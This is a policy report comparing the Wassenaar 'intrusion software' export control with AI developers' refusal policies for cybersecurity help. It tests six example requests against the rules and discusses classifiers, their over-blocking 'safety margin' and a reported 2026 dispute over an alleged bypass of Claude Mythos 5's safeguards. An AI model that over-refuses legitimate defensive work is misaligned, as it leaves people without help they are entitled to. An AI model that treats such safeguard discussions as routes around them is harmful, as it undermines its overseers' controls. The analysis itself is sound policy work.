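# Defining Forbidden Software by Function: Lessons from Intrusion Software Export Controls for AI Refusal Policies

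## Export controls, hacking tools and AI refusals: the background

An export control is a legal duty to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that keeps common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses, extended such controls to hacking tools. They defined the new category, "intrusion software", by its function, as software that evades or defeats a device's protections and then takes or alters data or redirects a program. Security companies and researchers objected that much of their own defensive work fitted this description, and governments spent years revising the text. AI developers now face a similar drafting problem, because a model that writes good software can also write attacks, and they have to state which cybersecurity help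 it must refuse.

Can such a rule define forbidden help by what the help enables, without relying on labels such as "malware"? Labels are short and most people roughly understand them, but a label reflects a judgment someone has already made about a program, so it gives little guidance to an official or AI system that still has to make one. A description of function seems firmer because anyone with the code can check it, but attackers and defenders write much of the same code.

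### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a defect in a program that weakens its security. An exploit is code or input that uses such a defect to make the program do something its owner did not allow. Not every vulnerability is exploitable, so researchers who find one often write a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the problem. Malware is harmful software, which Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, describe as the payload an intruder installs after using an exploit to gain access. The distinction matters legally because many countries already punish people who write or spread malware, while few regulate vulnerabilities or exploits.

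A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find the system's weak points. Testers use real exploits, often from a collection such as Metasploit, and an exploit's code doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the test. Command and control is the channel through which an operator sends instructions to software on a target's machine and receives the data it collects. Ordinary remote-support products have a similar channel.

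### How a dual-use export control works

Dual-use items have both civil and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for them. According to a BIS guide (2020), whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

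An exporter first looks for the item on the control list, where each entry has a number and a technical description. The exporter then compares the entry with a chart of destination countries and checks the recipient against the government's list of barred parties. An unlisted item can still need a licence if it is bound for an embargoed country or a prohibited use. The description of function is therefore only the first of several checks. An item that meets the description may still be exported with government approval. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, stresses that an export control is a licensing requirement and not a ban.

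Some exporters can use a licence exception instead of applying for a licence. BIS's *§ 740.1 Introduction* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. Exporters decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and using the exception certifies that they do. They keep records in case BIS asks for them.

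An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that national's home country. (Source code is the text that programmers write. The rule leaves out object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.) Showing someone the material or discussing it can count as a release, under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that this "deemed export" rule doesn't apply to US citizens and permanent residents, but many people on security teams are neither. In a July 2015 letter to BIS, quoted by SecurityWeek, four members of Congress pointed out that people who discover flaws often report them to anonymous email addresses and can't know who will read the message. They wrote that a duty to find out "could easily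 disrupt the entire reporting ecosystem".

Many of the list entries begin as international agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members in 2013 and has 42 now, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Its lists have no legal force until members write them into their own laws, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) explains, and no member can veto another's sale. Members update their laws slowly and continuously. In September 2026, the European Commission brought the EU's list into line with decisions from 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

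### FinFisher, Hacking Team and the 2013 addition

In July 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published an analysis of email attachments sent to activists in Bahrain. The attachments contained FinSpy, part of the FinFisher product line that Gamma, a British and German business, sold to police and intelligence agencies. FinSpy captured passwords and Skype calls and sent them to a command-and-control server in Bahrain. Researchers then scanned the internet for other servers that responded in the same distinctive way. Citizen Lab's *You Only Click Twice* (2013) reported such servers in 25 countries by March 2013, and its *For Their Eyes Only* (2013) raised the total to 36 countries a month later.

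Citizen Lab cautioned that a server in a country does not show that its police use FinFisher, because anyone can rent a machine from a hosting company. The individual samples are stronger evidence. One used photographs of members of Ginbot 7, an Ethiopian opposition group, as bait and communicated with a server on the state telephone company's network. Gamma replied to the earlier findings that the Bahraini copies were stolen demonstration versions and that the servers were not its product.

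Hacking Team, an Italian firm, sold a rival package called Remote Control System. Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014) listed suspected government users and traced the exploits used to install the package, some of which only required the target to open a Word document or view a web page. In July 2015, a year and a half after the Wassenaar decision, hackers released some 400 gigabytes of the company's files. The Intercept (2015) found proof in them of sales to agencies in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and several other countries. Sudan's intelligence service paid 960,000 euros in 2012.

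The files also record an early dispute over how to classify Hacking Team's software. When a United Nations panel monitoring sanctions on Sudan asked the company about its sales there, it answered that its product was not controlled as a weapon. Its lawyer wanted the company to have the same legal standing as "a sandwich vendor". The panel argued from the software's function, writing that software so well suited to military electronic intelligence might count as military equipment or assistance.

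Existing export law did little to restrict these sales. When Hacking Team asked a law firm about Bahrain in 2013, the lawyers found no set restriction in Italian or international law. Britain had told Gamma that it needed a licence to sell a version of FinSpy outside the EU, but the legal basis was the product's use of cryptography, according to Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*. Every web browser also uses cryptography. In autumn 2014, Italy froze all of Hacking Team's exports under a "catch-all" clause, which allows a government to stop an unlisted item because of its likely use. It lifted the freeze in November after the company had lobbied the military and the prime minister's office.

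France and Britain had both drawn criticism for allowing surveillance exports, and each proposed an addition to the Wassenaar lists (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The French proposal covered systems that analyse traffic across national networks. The British one, aimed at "offensive cyber tools", became the entry on intrusion software. Neither fit the Arrangement well. According to BIS's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, its purpose is regional and international security and stability, and its lists describe items by their technical properties. The drafters objected to who was buying FinFisher and how the buyers used it, but they had to describe the software itself. Experts who took part in the talks later told Just Security that they had wanted to curb large commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits and rootkits (tools that conceal software deep inside a system) that researchers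 use.

The main dates since then are these:

- December 2013: the Wassenaar states add intrusion software to their dual-use list.
- 2015: BIS proposes a US version of the control, and the security industry protests.
- December 2017: the Wassenaar states revise the text.
- October 2021: BIS issues an interim US rule.
- May 2022: BIS completes the US rule with BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022).
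- June 2026: the US government issues an export control directive on Claude Fable 5, an AI model, which its developer Anthropic (2026) discusses in a statement of 1 July.

### How an AI developer refuses

AI developers use several layers of safeguards to handle refusals. Anthropic says its own include written policy, model training, testing, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

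The usage policy is the developer's published rules on what people may do with its models. Like other legal prose, it can be unclear. Anthropic, for example, has had to reword its restrictions on surveillance, tracking and profiling to make them clearer, without changing what they allowed. Trained refusal is a behaviour of the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the model generalises from those examples to new ones, so nobody can look up exactly which requests it will refuse.

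A classifier is a separate and usually much smaller AI system that screens the exchange and blocks requests or answers it flags as harmful. A developer can make it stricter than the policy, so that it blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests a "safety margin".

Account enforcement comes last, when the developer warns, suspends or bans a user. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024 for usage policy violations of all kinds. It also reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, a success rate of about 4%. That rate is a poor estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken, because about 97% of the banned accounts never appealed.

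The comparison with export control is limited because a licensing officer knows the exporter, the customer and the stated use, and can ask for more information, whereas a classifier has only the text and must act while the user waits. Mistakes also have different consequences. An overly broad export rule puts honest companies through paperwork and delay, but an overly broad refusal policy withholds help altogether unless the developer also runs a verified access programme, which relaxes the safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked.

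### Four ways to draw the line

A rule that forbids software by label, such as "malware", "spyware" or "cyber weapon", depends on people applying the label honestly, and sellers have reasons not to. Gamma, for example, marketed FinSpy as a "remote monitoring solution". James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in March 2013 that companies often brand such products as tools for lawful interception or defensive research.

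A capability-based rule defines the software, or the help, it covers by what it can do. This fitted FinFisher and Hacking Team well because both firms advertised the functions at issue. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* quotes brochures in which Hacking Team promised to bypass antivirus programs and personal firewalls, and FinFisher claimed to get past 40 antivirus systems. The weakness of such a rule is that it also covers products that do the same things for other reasons.

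Purpose is a third basis for a rule. Phrases such as "specially designed" limit a rule to products made for a particular purpose and exclude those that merely happen to have the capability. Much of the evidence of purpose lies outside the code, so Anderson urges export officials to look at a product's advertising and customers as well as its specification.

The last approach, authorisation, depends on whether someone entitled to give permission has given it, so it can treat two identical programs differently. Permission may come from the owner of the target machine, a government that grants a licence, or a developer that has vetted the user.

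Most working rules mix these approaches. The 2013 entry joins a capability clause to the words "specially designed", and leaves authorisation to the licence.

Any of the four can be over-inclusive, covering things its drafters did not mean to cover, or under-inclusive, missing things they did. Privacy International saw both problems in the 2013 additions. It thought the French entry too narrow because a product had to meet all of a series of conditions, including working on a national-grade network, extracting and indexing content, searching by personal identifiers and mapping a person's relationships. A seller could escape control by failing any one of them. It thought the definition of intrusion software too broad. Anderson, who compared both entries with sales brochures and technical manuals, judged both narrow. Careful readers who shared the drafters' aims therefore disagreed about how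 much the definition of intrusion software covered, and the way to settle such a disagreement is to test the wording on particular cases.

### Six test requests

This report uses six requests to an AI model as its cases, and counting a rule's errors on them requires some view of the right answers. Requests A, B and C are everyday defensive work, so a rule that blocks them is over-inclusive. D and E are requests for spyware and ransomware that use neither word, and a rule that allows them is under-inclusive. The right answer to F depends on whose server is involved.

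- (A) Find and fix a memory flaw in one's own code. A memory flaw lets a program read or write outside the space set aside for it. An attacker also begins by finding one, and the model usually cannot tell who owns the code.
- (B) Write a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw, to check that a patch works. The same exploit will open any machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch.
- (C) Write a library that intercepts other programs' functions, for an endpoint security product (software that guards individual computers). Programmers call this technique hooking. Symantec and FireEye, two security vendors, complained that the Wassenaar definition encompassed products that work this way, as Hinck reports.
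- (D) Write a remote administration tool that hides from the device's user. Support staff use remote administration all the time. Hiding it is what FinSpy and Remote Control System were for.
- (E) Write a program that encrypts files across a network and deletes the backups. Companies routinely encrypt their files and routinely delete old backups. A program that does both at once leaves the owner with nothing to restore, which is how ransomware gangs extract payment.
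- (F) Write a traffic generator able to overwhelm a server, described as load testing. Engineers run load tests to learn how much demand their own service can bear. Against a stranger's server the same traffic is a denial-of-service attack.

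## What the 2013 definition of intrusion software covers and misses

The Wassenaar states defined intrusion software, then separately required licences for the systems and know-how used to create, deliver and run it. Anderson thinks this separation is partly why so many people misunderstood the control, since a reader who stops at the definition can easily mistake it for the list of controlled items.

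### The definition, clause by clause

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) contains the agreed wording. Reduced to its logic, it makes a program intrusion software when both of these clauses hold and no exception applies:

- **Evasion clause:** its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures".
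- **Effect clause:** it extracts data, or modifies data, or changes a program's standard execution path so that outside instructions can run.

In one line: (avoid monitoring OR defeat protection) AND (extract OR modify OR redirect) AND NOT exempt.

Monitoring tools are software or devices that watch how a system behaves or which processes run on it, such as antivirus products, endpoint security products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for making code run safely, and a technical note gives three examples. Data execution prevention marks parts of memory as data, so the processor won't run code an attacker puts there. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. A sandbox confines a program to a limited set of files and functions.

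On its own, the effect clause is very broad. It has no threshold for how much data a program takes or how sensitive the data is. The standard execution path is the order in which a program's instructions normally run, and an exploit typically diverts it to instructions the attacker supplies.

The evasion clause is therefore the main limit on the definition's scope. Backup software copies and changes data, but the definition doesn't cover it because it neither avoids detection nor defeats protective countermeasures. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) excludes port scanners, packet sniffers and vulnerability scanners on similar grounds. It also excludes any penetration testing tool not designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, but this overlooks the part of the clause about defeating countermeasures. A tool that every antivirus program would detect can still qualify by defeating ASLR.

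The words "specially designed" apply only to the evasion clause. The makers must have intended the software to get past a defence, but the software need only perform the extraction or redirection. The definition therefore does not require any intent to spy or cause damage. Neither clause depends on whether the device's owner agreed.

### The exceptions

A note removes several kinds of product from the definition:

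- hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine;
- debuggers, with which programmers pause and inspect a running program;
- reverse-engineering tools, which help an analyst work out how a compiled program functions;
- digital rights management software, which restricts copying;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their equipment.

The tracking exception looks like the easiest for a spyware seller to abuse. Anderson thought the risk was small, because asset tracking implies that the installer owns the device, and an owner's tracking software shouldn't need to evade antivirus programs. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, Privacy International worried that the experts had named debuggers but not security research products, and could not tell why.

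Two general notes that apply across the Wassenaar lists provide further exemptions. One exempts software that is generally available to the public and needs no substantial support from the seller. The other exempts technical information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Both depend on how the software or information circulates, not on what the software does.

### Controlling the tools around the software

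The items that need a licence are on the control list itself, here with their US numbers:

- **4A005:** systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- **4D004:** software specially designed or modified for the same four tasks.
- **4E001.c:** technology for developing intrusion software, where "technology" means technical data and assistance.

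Related entries also control the tools and know-how for making these items. The current US text, set out by the law firm Akin Gump (2022), uses "command and control" where the 2013 text had operation and communication.

None of these lines covers intrusion software itself. People involved in the drafting told Privacy International that it was left out because a control on malware would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples. A British official gave two more reasons in slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected device could become an export violation, since someone who flew abroad with an infected laptop would have exported the infection.

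The FinFisher catalogue shows the arrangement working as intended. Under Anderson's classification, the FinSpy program on a target's phone is intrusion software and needs no licence. Licences are required for the server that communicates with it, the console an officer uses to operate it, and the FinFly products that install it, for example by tampering with a download. A police force has little use for the program without these other products, so licensing them was enough.

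BIS accepts that a payload on a target's machine may also command or deliver other intrusion software, and it treats such a payload as intrusion software, which needs no licence. On that reading, 4D004 doesn't cover a worm that carries its own means of spreading, but it would cover a separate program for spreading the worm.

Unlike the other two entries, the technology entry applies to intrusion software directly. An exploit can be exported freely, but exporting unpublished know-how for developing one may require a licence. In 2015 BIS read this entry as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It is also the closest of the three to what an AI model provides, since a model that explains how to build an implant is giving technical assistance.

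### Basic operations and whole products

Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) made the most detailed technical objection to this text in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*. They argued that the definition is written at the wrong level of detail. Its clauses describe operations such as redirecting a program, which they consider as basic to software as taking roots is to mathematics, while its exceptions name finished products. Engineers build products from components, and components from smaller components, so a list of permitted products leaves out many others that people build from the same operations.

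Bratus and colleagues' first example is the debugger. One of its components inserts breakpoints, which interrupt the program under examination and divert control of it. Another is the graphical interface the programmer uses. The debugger as a whole is exempt, but if a researcher releases the breakpoint component without the interface, a reasonable judge might decide that it isn't a debugger and so isn't exempt. They add that most progress in debugging happens in such components.

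Bratus and colleagues use Detours, a Microsoft library, as their main example. It intercepts Windows functions by rewriting their code in memory, and it can attach extra code to existing program files. This is the hooking technique of request C. Malware authors use Detours to load their own code into other people's programs. Developers also use hooking to debug or tune software, and to patch old systems that came without an upgrade mechanism, including some that run critical infrastructure. Bratus and colleagues count the Detours components that manage and automate its changes as controlled items.

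Breakpoints and Detours are weaker examples than they look. Both easily satisfy the effect clause, but the definition also requires them to satisfy the evasion clause. Microsoft's description of Detours, as Bratus and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention avoiding antivirus programs or defeating a protection. A careful official could clear both tools for not meeting the evasion clause.

Hot-patching is harder to exclude from the definition. Operators of servers that must run around the clock repair software while it is running. Because ASLR moves code around in memory, the patching tool has to scan for recognisable patterns to find the code it will replace. It then changes the running program. The tool has thus bypassed a protection that the definition names and had one of the effects it lists. The paper treats memory scanning as too elementary to reveal intent. A defender of the text would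 answer that the tool was designed to patch, and that getting past ASLR was incidental. Whether that answer succeeds depends on the legal meaning of "specially designed".

Experts disagree more openly about phone jailbreaking, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions and so defeats the phone's sandbox. The makers of one iPhone jailbreak delivered it through a browser flaw, so the owner only had to visit a web page. Bratus and colleagues thought the definition covered all of this. Privacy International thought it did not cover jailbreaking software, and Anderson agreed, because anyone could get the software. In 2022, BIS agreed in part with Bratus and colleagues. It said that 4D004 would cover a commercially sold tool specially designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits but not a publicly available one, so whether a tool is controlled depends on how its maker distributes it, even if the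 function is the same.

In October, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues published a longer version with a fourth author, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014), which examined the definition's clauses. They doubted that most programs have a "standard" execution path. Firefox alone had more than ten thousand add-ons, each of which mixes outside instructions with the browser's own. They suggested that the phrase makes sense only if "standard" means what the developers expected.

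They also thought that "defeating protective countermeasures" was a poor way to describe software. Someone writing an exploit faces both deliberate protections and accidental obstacles, such as a flaw that corrupts too little memory to be useful, and analyzes both the same way. Defenders meet the same obstacles. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path, at a time when Microsoft offered no such product. This is the best evidence that request C describes normal defensive engineering, although it doesn't show that the evasion clause covered BlackIce. Anderson lists BlackIce and antivirus products among the things that are not intrusion software.

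### Why controlling "generation" penalises automation

Even if officials read the definition as narrowly as Anderson does, the word "generation" in 4A005 and 4D004 would still be a problem, because it covers tools that write exploits, and defenders want those tools too.

The research field of automatic exploit generation grew out of software verification. An ordinary verification tool checks that a program satisfies a safety property, which is a statement of what counts as safe. An exploit generator replaces the safety property with an "exploitability" property, searches for a path through the program on which that property holds, and produces an exploit as proof. The proof is useful because large programs contain more bugs than their developers can fix at once, many of those bugs are harmless, and a working exploit shows which ones are urgent.

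The usual defences of the definition's text are weakest for tools that generate exploits. An exploit for a modern system commonly has to get past data execution prevention or ASLR, so it meets the evasion clause, and a tool built to produce such exploits is specially designed for generation on any ordinary reading. The exemptions for research and public software protect an academic prototype but not the commercial product that follows. Bratus and colleagues point out that this kind of research is proven on real software only once a company pays professional developers to scale it up.

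The 2013 text distinguishes between a program and the means of producing it, but engineers keep moving work from one to the other. Programmers first write something by hand, later move the common parts into a library, and later still write a tool that generates the code from a short instruction. Compilers came about in this way, and so did most of the layers in a modern build system. This makes it hard to say at which step uncontrolled code becomes a controlled tool.

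The paper's example from security is return-oriented programming, in which the attacker brings no code but strings together snippets already in the target. The first defences didn't account for software that could find the snippets automatically. Researchers with experience of attacks expected such software, but vendors were less sure until somebody built compilers that did this. The compilers gave defenders a proper standard for testing their systems, and according to the paper, they clearly fall under the control.

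The drafters left malware samples off the list so that researchers could communicate. But in the October version, Bratus and colleagues say that researchers now mostly need to exchange the frameworks that find flaws and generate exploits, which the list does cover. They expected large companies to absorb the cost of licences, and individuals and start-ups to drop out.

All of this was a forecast, made before the United States had proposed its rule and without any count of abandoned projects or refused licences. There is also a decent argument for the drafters' choice to cover automation. Automation turned hacking from a skill into a product that a police force could buy, and a control that excluded it would have missed most of what FinFisher sold. But the term "generation" doesn't separate a tool for finding a company's own flaws from one that equips customers to exploit other people's.

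### The reply that only surveillance platforms count

Negotiators responded to the early criticism by telling Just Security that they were targeting large commercial surveillance systems. BIS later summarised the controls similarly, as covering "command and delivery platforms".

The 2013 text has no such limit, although its drafters wrote one into the companion entry on network surveillance. 4D004 sets no minimum size, applies regardless of the customer, and requires software to perform only one of the four tasks. A short script that installs a rootkit delivers intrusion software. A Just Security article asked whether the controlled item would then be the line of code that installs "rootkit.exe" or the one that installs "finfisher.exe". It also asked when a line of code is specially designed to install intrusion software rather than any software package.

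Governments also applied the text to products other than surveillance platforms. In 2015 BIS stated that the new entries include penetration testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement slides of 2017 give a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement and penetration testing software as examples of controlled items, and list malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source testing tools as not controlled. The negotiators may well have been sincere, but their intention didn't bind later officials.

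Anderson's defence is better because he argues from the text, product by product. He finds that the control leaves out Metasploit, private research on exploits, antivirus products, jailbreaks and fuzzers (programs that feed random or malformed input to software until it fails). Some of these, such as antivirus products, are left out because of the definition itself. But Metasploit can use exploits to gain remote access to a device, as a controlled product does, and is left out only because the public can get it without much help from a seller. A firm that offered the same framework to selected customers, with substantial support, would lose that protection.

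Privacy International hoped that national authorities would handle the hard cases sensibly. A British exporter can ask officials for a ruling on a product, and they consider what it was originally designed to do. This protects companies that have time to ask, but it makes the answer depend on the ministry. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) still reports that states interpret the control-list categories differently.

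### The six requests under the 2013 text

The table applies the definition and the control entries to the software each request would produce, leaving aside the general exemptions for public software and research.

| Request | Evasion clause | Effect clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix a memory flaw | Not met | Not met | Outside, correctly |
| B: proof-of-concept exploit | Usually met, by defeating ASLR or data execution prevention | Met: redirects a program | Intrusion software. The exploit needs no licence, but know-how for writing it may. Arguably over-inclusive |
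| C: hooking library for a security product | Disputed: it may have to find functions that ASLR has moved | Met: redirects programs | Intrusion software on a broad reading, and the console that deploys it then needs a licence. Over-inclusive |
| D: hidden remote administration tool | Met only if it hides from monitoring tools | Met: extracts or modifies data | The operator's console needs a licence if the tool evades monitoring. Otherwise under-inclusive |
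| E: encrypt files, delete backups | Not met as worded | Met: modifies data | Outside. Under-inclusive |
| F: traffic generator | Not met | Not met | Outside. Under-inclusive if the server is a stranger's |

Request D is the closest to FinFisher, but whether it meets the definition depends on how the program hides. The evasion clause is about hiding from monitoring tools, and the person holding the phone is not one. A program that shows no icon or window but that any antivirus product could detect doesn't meet the clause. A program that hides from the device's own list of running processes is harder to classify, because the technical note covers anything that monitors processes.

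Even a tool that meets both clauses can be exempt if it is easy to buy. Anderson observes that the exemption for publicly available software covers the cheap spyware that people install on the phones of spouses and children. Other laws may forbid its sale. Bromley and Brockmann describe a similar gap in the controls on other surveillance equipment, where companies have reportedly exported phone forensics tools that need no licence because they fall short of the technical standards. Governments can cover such gaps with a catch-all clause, but they must then judge a tool's likely use instead of relying on the description.

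Request E falls outside the definition for a simpler reason. The drafters were thinking of covert surveillance, so they required evasion. Ransomware can do all its damage without evading detection, and the attacker must eventually reveal the attack to collect a payment. Adding antivirus evasion to the request would make the program intrusion software, but 4D004 would still not cover it, because the program is the payload. Only a separate tool for generating, controlling or delivering it would need a licence.

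The effect clause does not cover Request F. A flood of traffic stops a server from responding to its users, but it doesn't take or change data or divert a program's execution. The existing wording can't be read to cover this kind of attack, so the drafters would have had to add another effect, such as making a system unavailable. That addition would also have covered every legitimate load test.

If an AI developer copied only the definition and had its model refuse to write anything it covers, the model would refuse Request B and most other requests for proof-of-concept exploits. If the developer also copied the control entries, the model would write the exploit but refuse to build a framework for producing exploits, and might refuse to explain the technique. The second policy protects the exchange of samples, as the drafters intended, but it makes less sense for a model because a user can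 keep asking for individual exploits without needing the framework.

### Whether an AI model falls under 4D004

4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software. AI models can now write exploits, which raises the question of whether 4D004 covers such models.

A general-purpose model probably does not count as software designed to generate intrusion software, because its developer trains it on text and code of every kind, and the ability to write exploits comes with the ability to program. Privacy International reported after its talks with the drafters that an item would not be controlled merely because it could be useful for intrusion, and Anderson likewise thought that technology with an incidental use for a controlled purpose was unlikely to be covered. The words "or modified" make the answer less certain if a company trains a model further on writing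 exploits, or builds it into a system that finds a flaw, writes the exploit, tests it and tries again. The result is close to the exploit generators that Bratus and colleagues described in 2014, and it would be hard to argue that it was not designed to generate intrusion software.

Even if a model met the description, giving customers access to it might not count as an export. Most customers use a model through an API, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back, while the model's software stays on those servers. BIS states that running penetration testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the export rules do not control services. It also places publicly available software outside the rules, which would seem to exempt a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

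The model's answers do cross the border, and the technology entry matters more for them than 4D004. BIS doesn't control exploits themselves, but an explanation of how to develop intrusion software may be controlled technology. Read literally, the rules could therefore let a model send a working exploit abroad without a licence but require one before it explained how the exploit works. An analysis in Just Security argues more generally that frontier models can likely generate technical information that US rules control, although those rules were designed for discrete transfers.

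The US government has since restricted two models by another route. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026).

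The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order was probably based on the power to "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence, and notes that no export control had previously restricted access to the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a provision on emerging and foundational technologies. Neither Hoefer nor the Just Security analysis of the order discusses 4D004.

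That choice of route suggests that officials didn't think the existing entry covered the models. It isn't proof, because licence exceptions now let many exports under 4D004 go ahead without an application, and a government that wanted to stop all access would have needed something stronger anyway. For a time, US rules had an entry, 4E091, for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Frontier AI as Dual-Use Power* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that an interim final rule has since removed it.

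The behaviour that prompted the order is in dispute. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* quotes Anthropic as saying that the supposed bypass of its safeguards "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix the flaws. This is almost the same as request A, which the 2013 definition does not cover. Hoefer cautions that almost everything on the public record is second-hand, and that some reporting points to a different motive, the fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

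Hoefer also asks what is exported when a foreigner queries a model: the weights, the act of running it, or the capability. The Commerce Department later allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* concludes that, under the department's reasoning, giving someone access to an AI capability is much like giving them controlled technical knowledge, and that lawyers can still dispute whether existing law supports this.

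## Narrowing a functional definition by purpose, consent or component

Drafters can make a capability clause like the 2013 one cover less defensive software by adding a condition about the maker's purpose, the consent of the people affected, or the part of an attack the software supplies. Each condition depends on a different kind of evidence, and a court can collect far more of this evidence than an AI model can.

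### How US export law applies "specially designed"

"Specially designed" sounds like a phrase about what the maker had in mind. US law gives it a more mechanical meaning, under a definition that took effect in October 2013, two months before the Wassenaar states added intrusion software to their list. Officials call the method "catch and release", according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The current text from BIS catches an item in either of two ways:

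- **(a)(1):** its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or functions in a control entry.
- **(a)(2):** it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a listed item.

Paragraph (b) then releases some of the parts and software that paragraph (a) has caught. Two releases deal with screws and similar hardware, and with items on which the government has already ruled. The others matter more for software:

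- **(b)(3):** it matches something that already serves an unlisted or lightly controlled product in production.
- **(b)(4) and (b)(6):** its makers developed it knowing that it would also, or only, serve such products.
- **(b)(5):** its makers developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

BIS explains "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener also sends an encoded signal that makes another device act, and someone could connect it to a charge. But the entry doesn't cover it, because it has a short range and simpler encoding than such equipment usually requires. The entry does cover a device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps.

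The same reasoning helps with hot-patching tools, which Bratus and colleagues thought the Wassenaar definition covered because they get past ASLR. An administrator permits such a tool to read the memory it searches, whereas an exploit must work out the memory layout without permission. An official could therefore treat the patching tool, but not the exploit, like the garage door opener.

Request C is for the hooking library of an endpoint security product. BIS's guidance points exporters to (a)(1) when an entry names a particular function. Like the patching tool, the library runs with permission and can usually get a function's location from the operating system, so (a)(1) probably doesn't cover it. But some security products also conceal their hooks so that malware can't remove them, and a strict official might call that a property peculiarly responsible for avoiding detection. The vendor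 would then need a release.

Release (b)(3) is unlikely to help because the software must match an existing product in design, logic flow and algorithms, and newly written code will seldom match that closely. Release (b)(5) is also doubtful because the vendor wrote the library for one type of product, though a general hooking library such as Detours has a better claim. Release (b)(4) or (b)(6) fits best if the security product is itself unlisted or lightly controlled. To use either, the vendor must have documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, even if the library is harmless.

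This test is easier to administer than an inquiry into motives, but its results can fail to reflect purpose at all. BIS says the original design intent is irrelevant under (b)(3). Under the other development releases, it doesn't matter who bought the software first or which customers dominate the market. A firm that planned from the beginning to sell a component to both ordinary software companies and spyware makers could keep its release even if only the spyware makers bought it. The Wassenaar entries also cover software "modified" for a controlled task, so software released from "specially designed" may still be controlled.

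### Defining the tool by the crime

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, uses a more literal purpose test. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise the production, sale and distribution of programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or with a system. Because these offences specify the harm, the definition doesn't need to describe the code.

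This makes Article 6 broader than the Wassenaar definition. Ransomware interferes with data whether or not it evades antivirus software, so Article 6 can cover request E. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives programs that generate denial-of-service attacks as an example of system interference, so Article 6 also covers request F if the user made the generator for that purpose.

The drafters argued at length over the word "primarily". They considered covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but expected that this would create "insurmountable difficulties of proof" for prosecutors. They also rejected the broader option of covering every device and relying on the defendant's intent alone. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. Prosecutors must also prove a direct intent that someone use the device for one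 of the listed crimes, and a separate paragraph protects tools for authorised testing.

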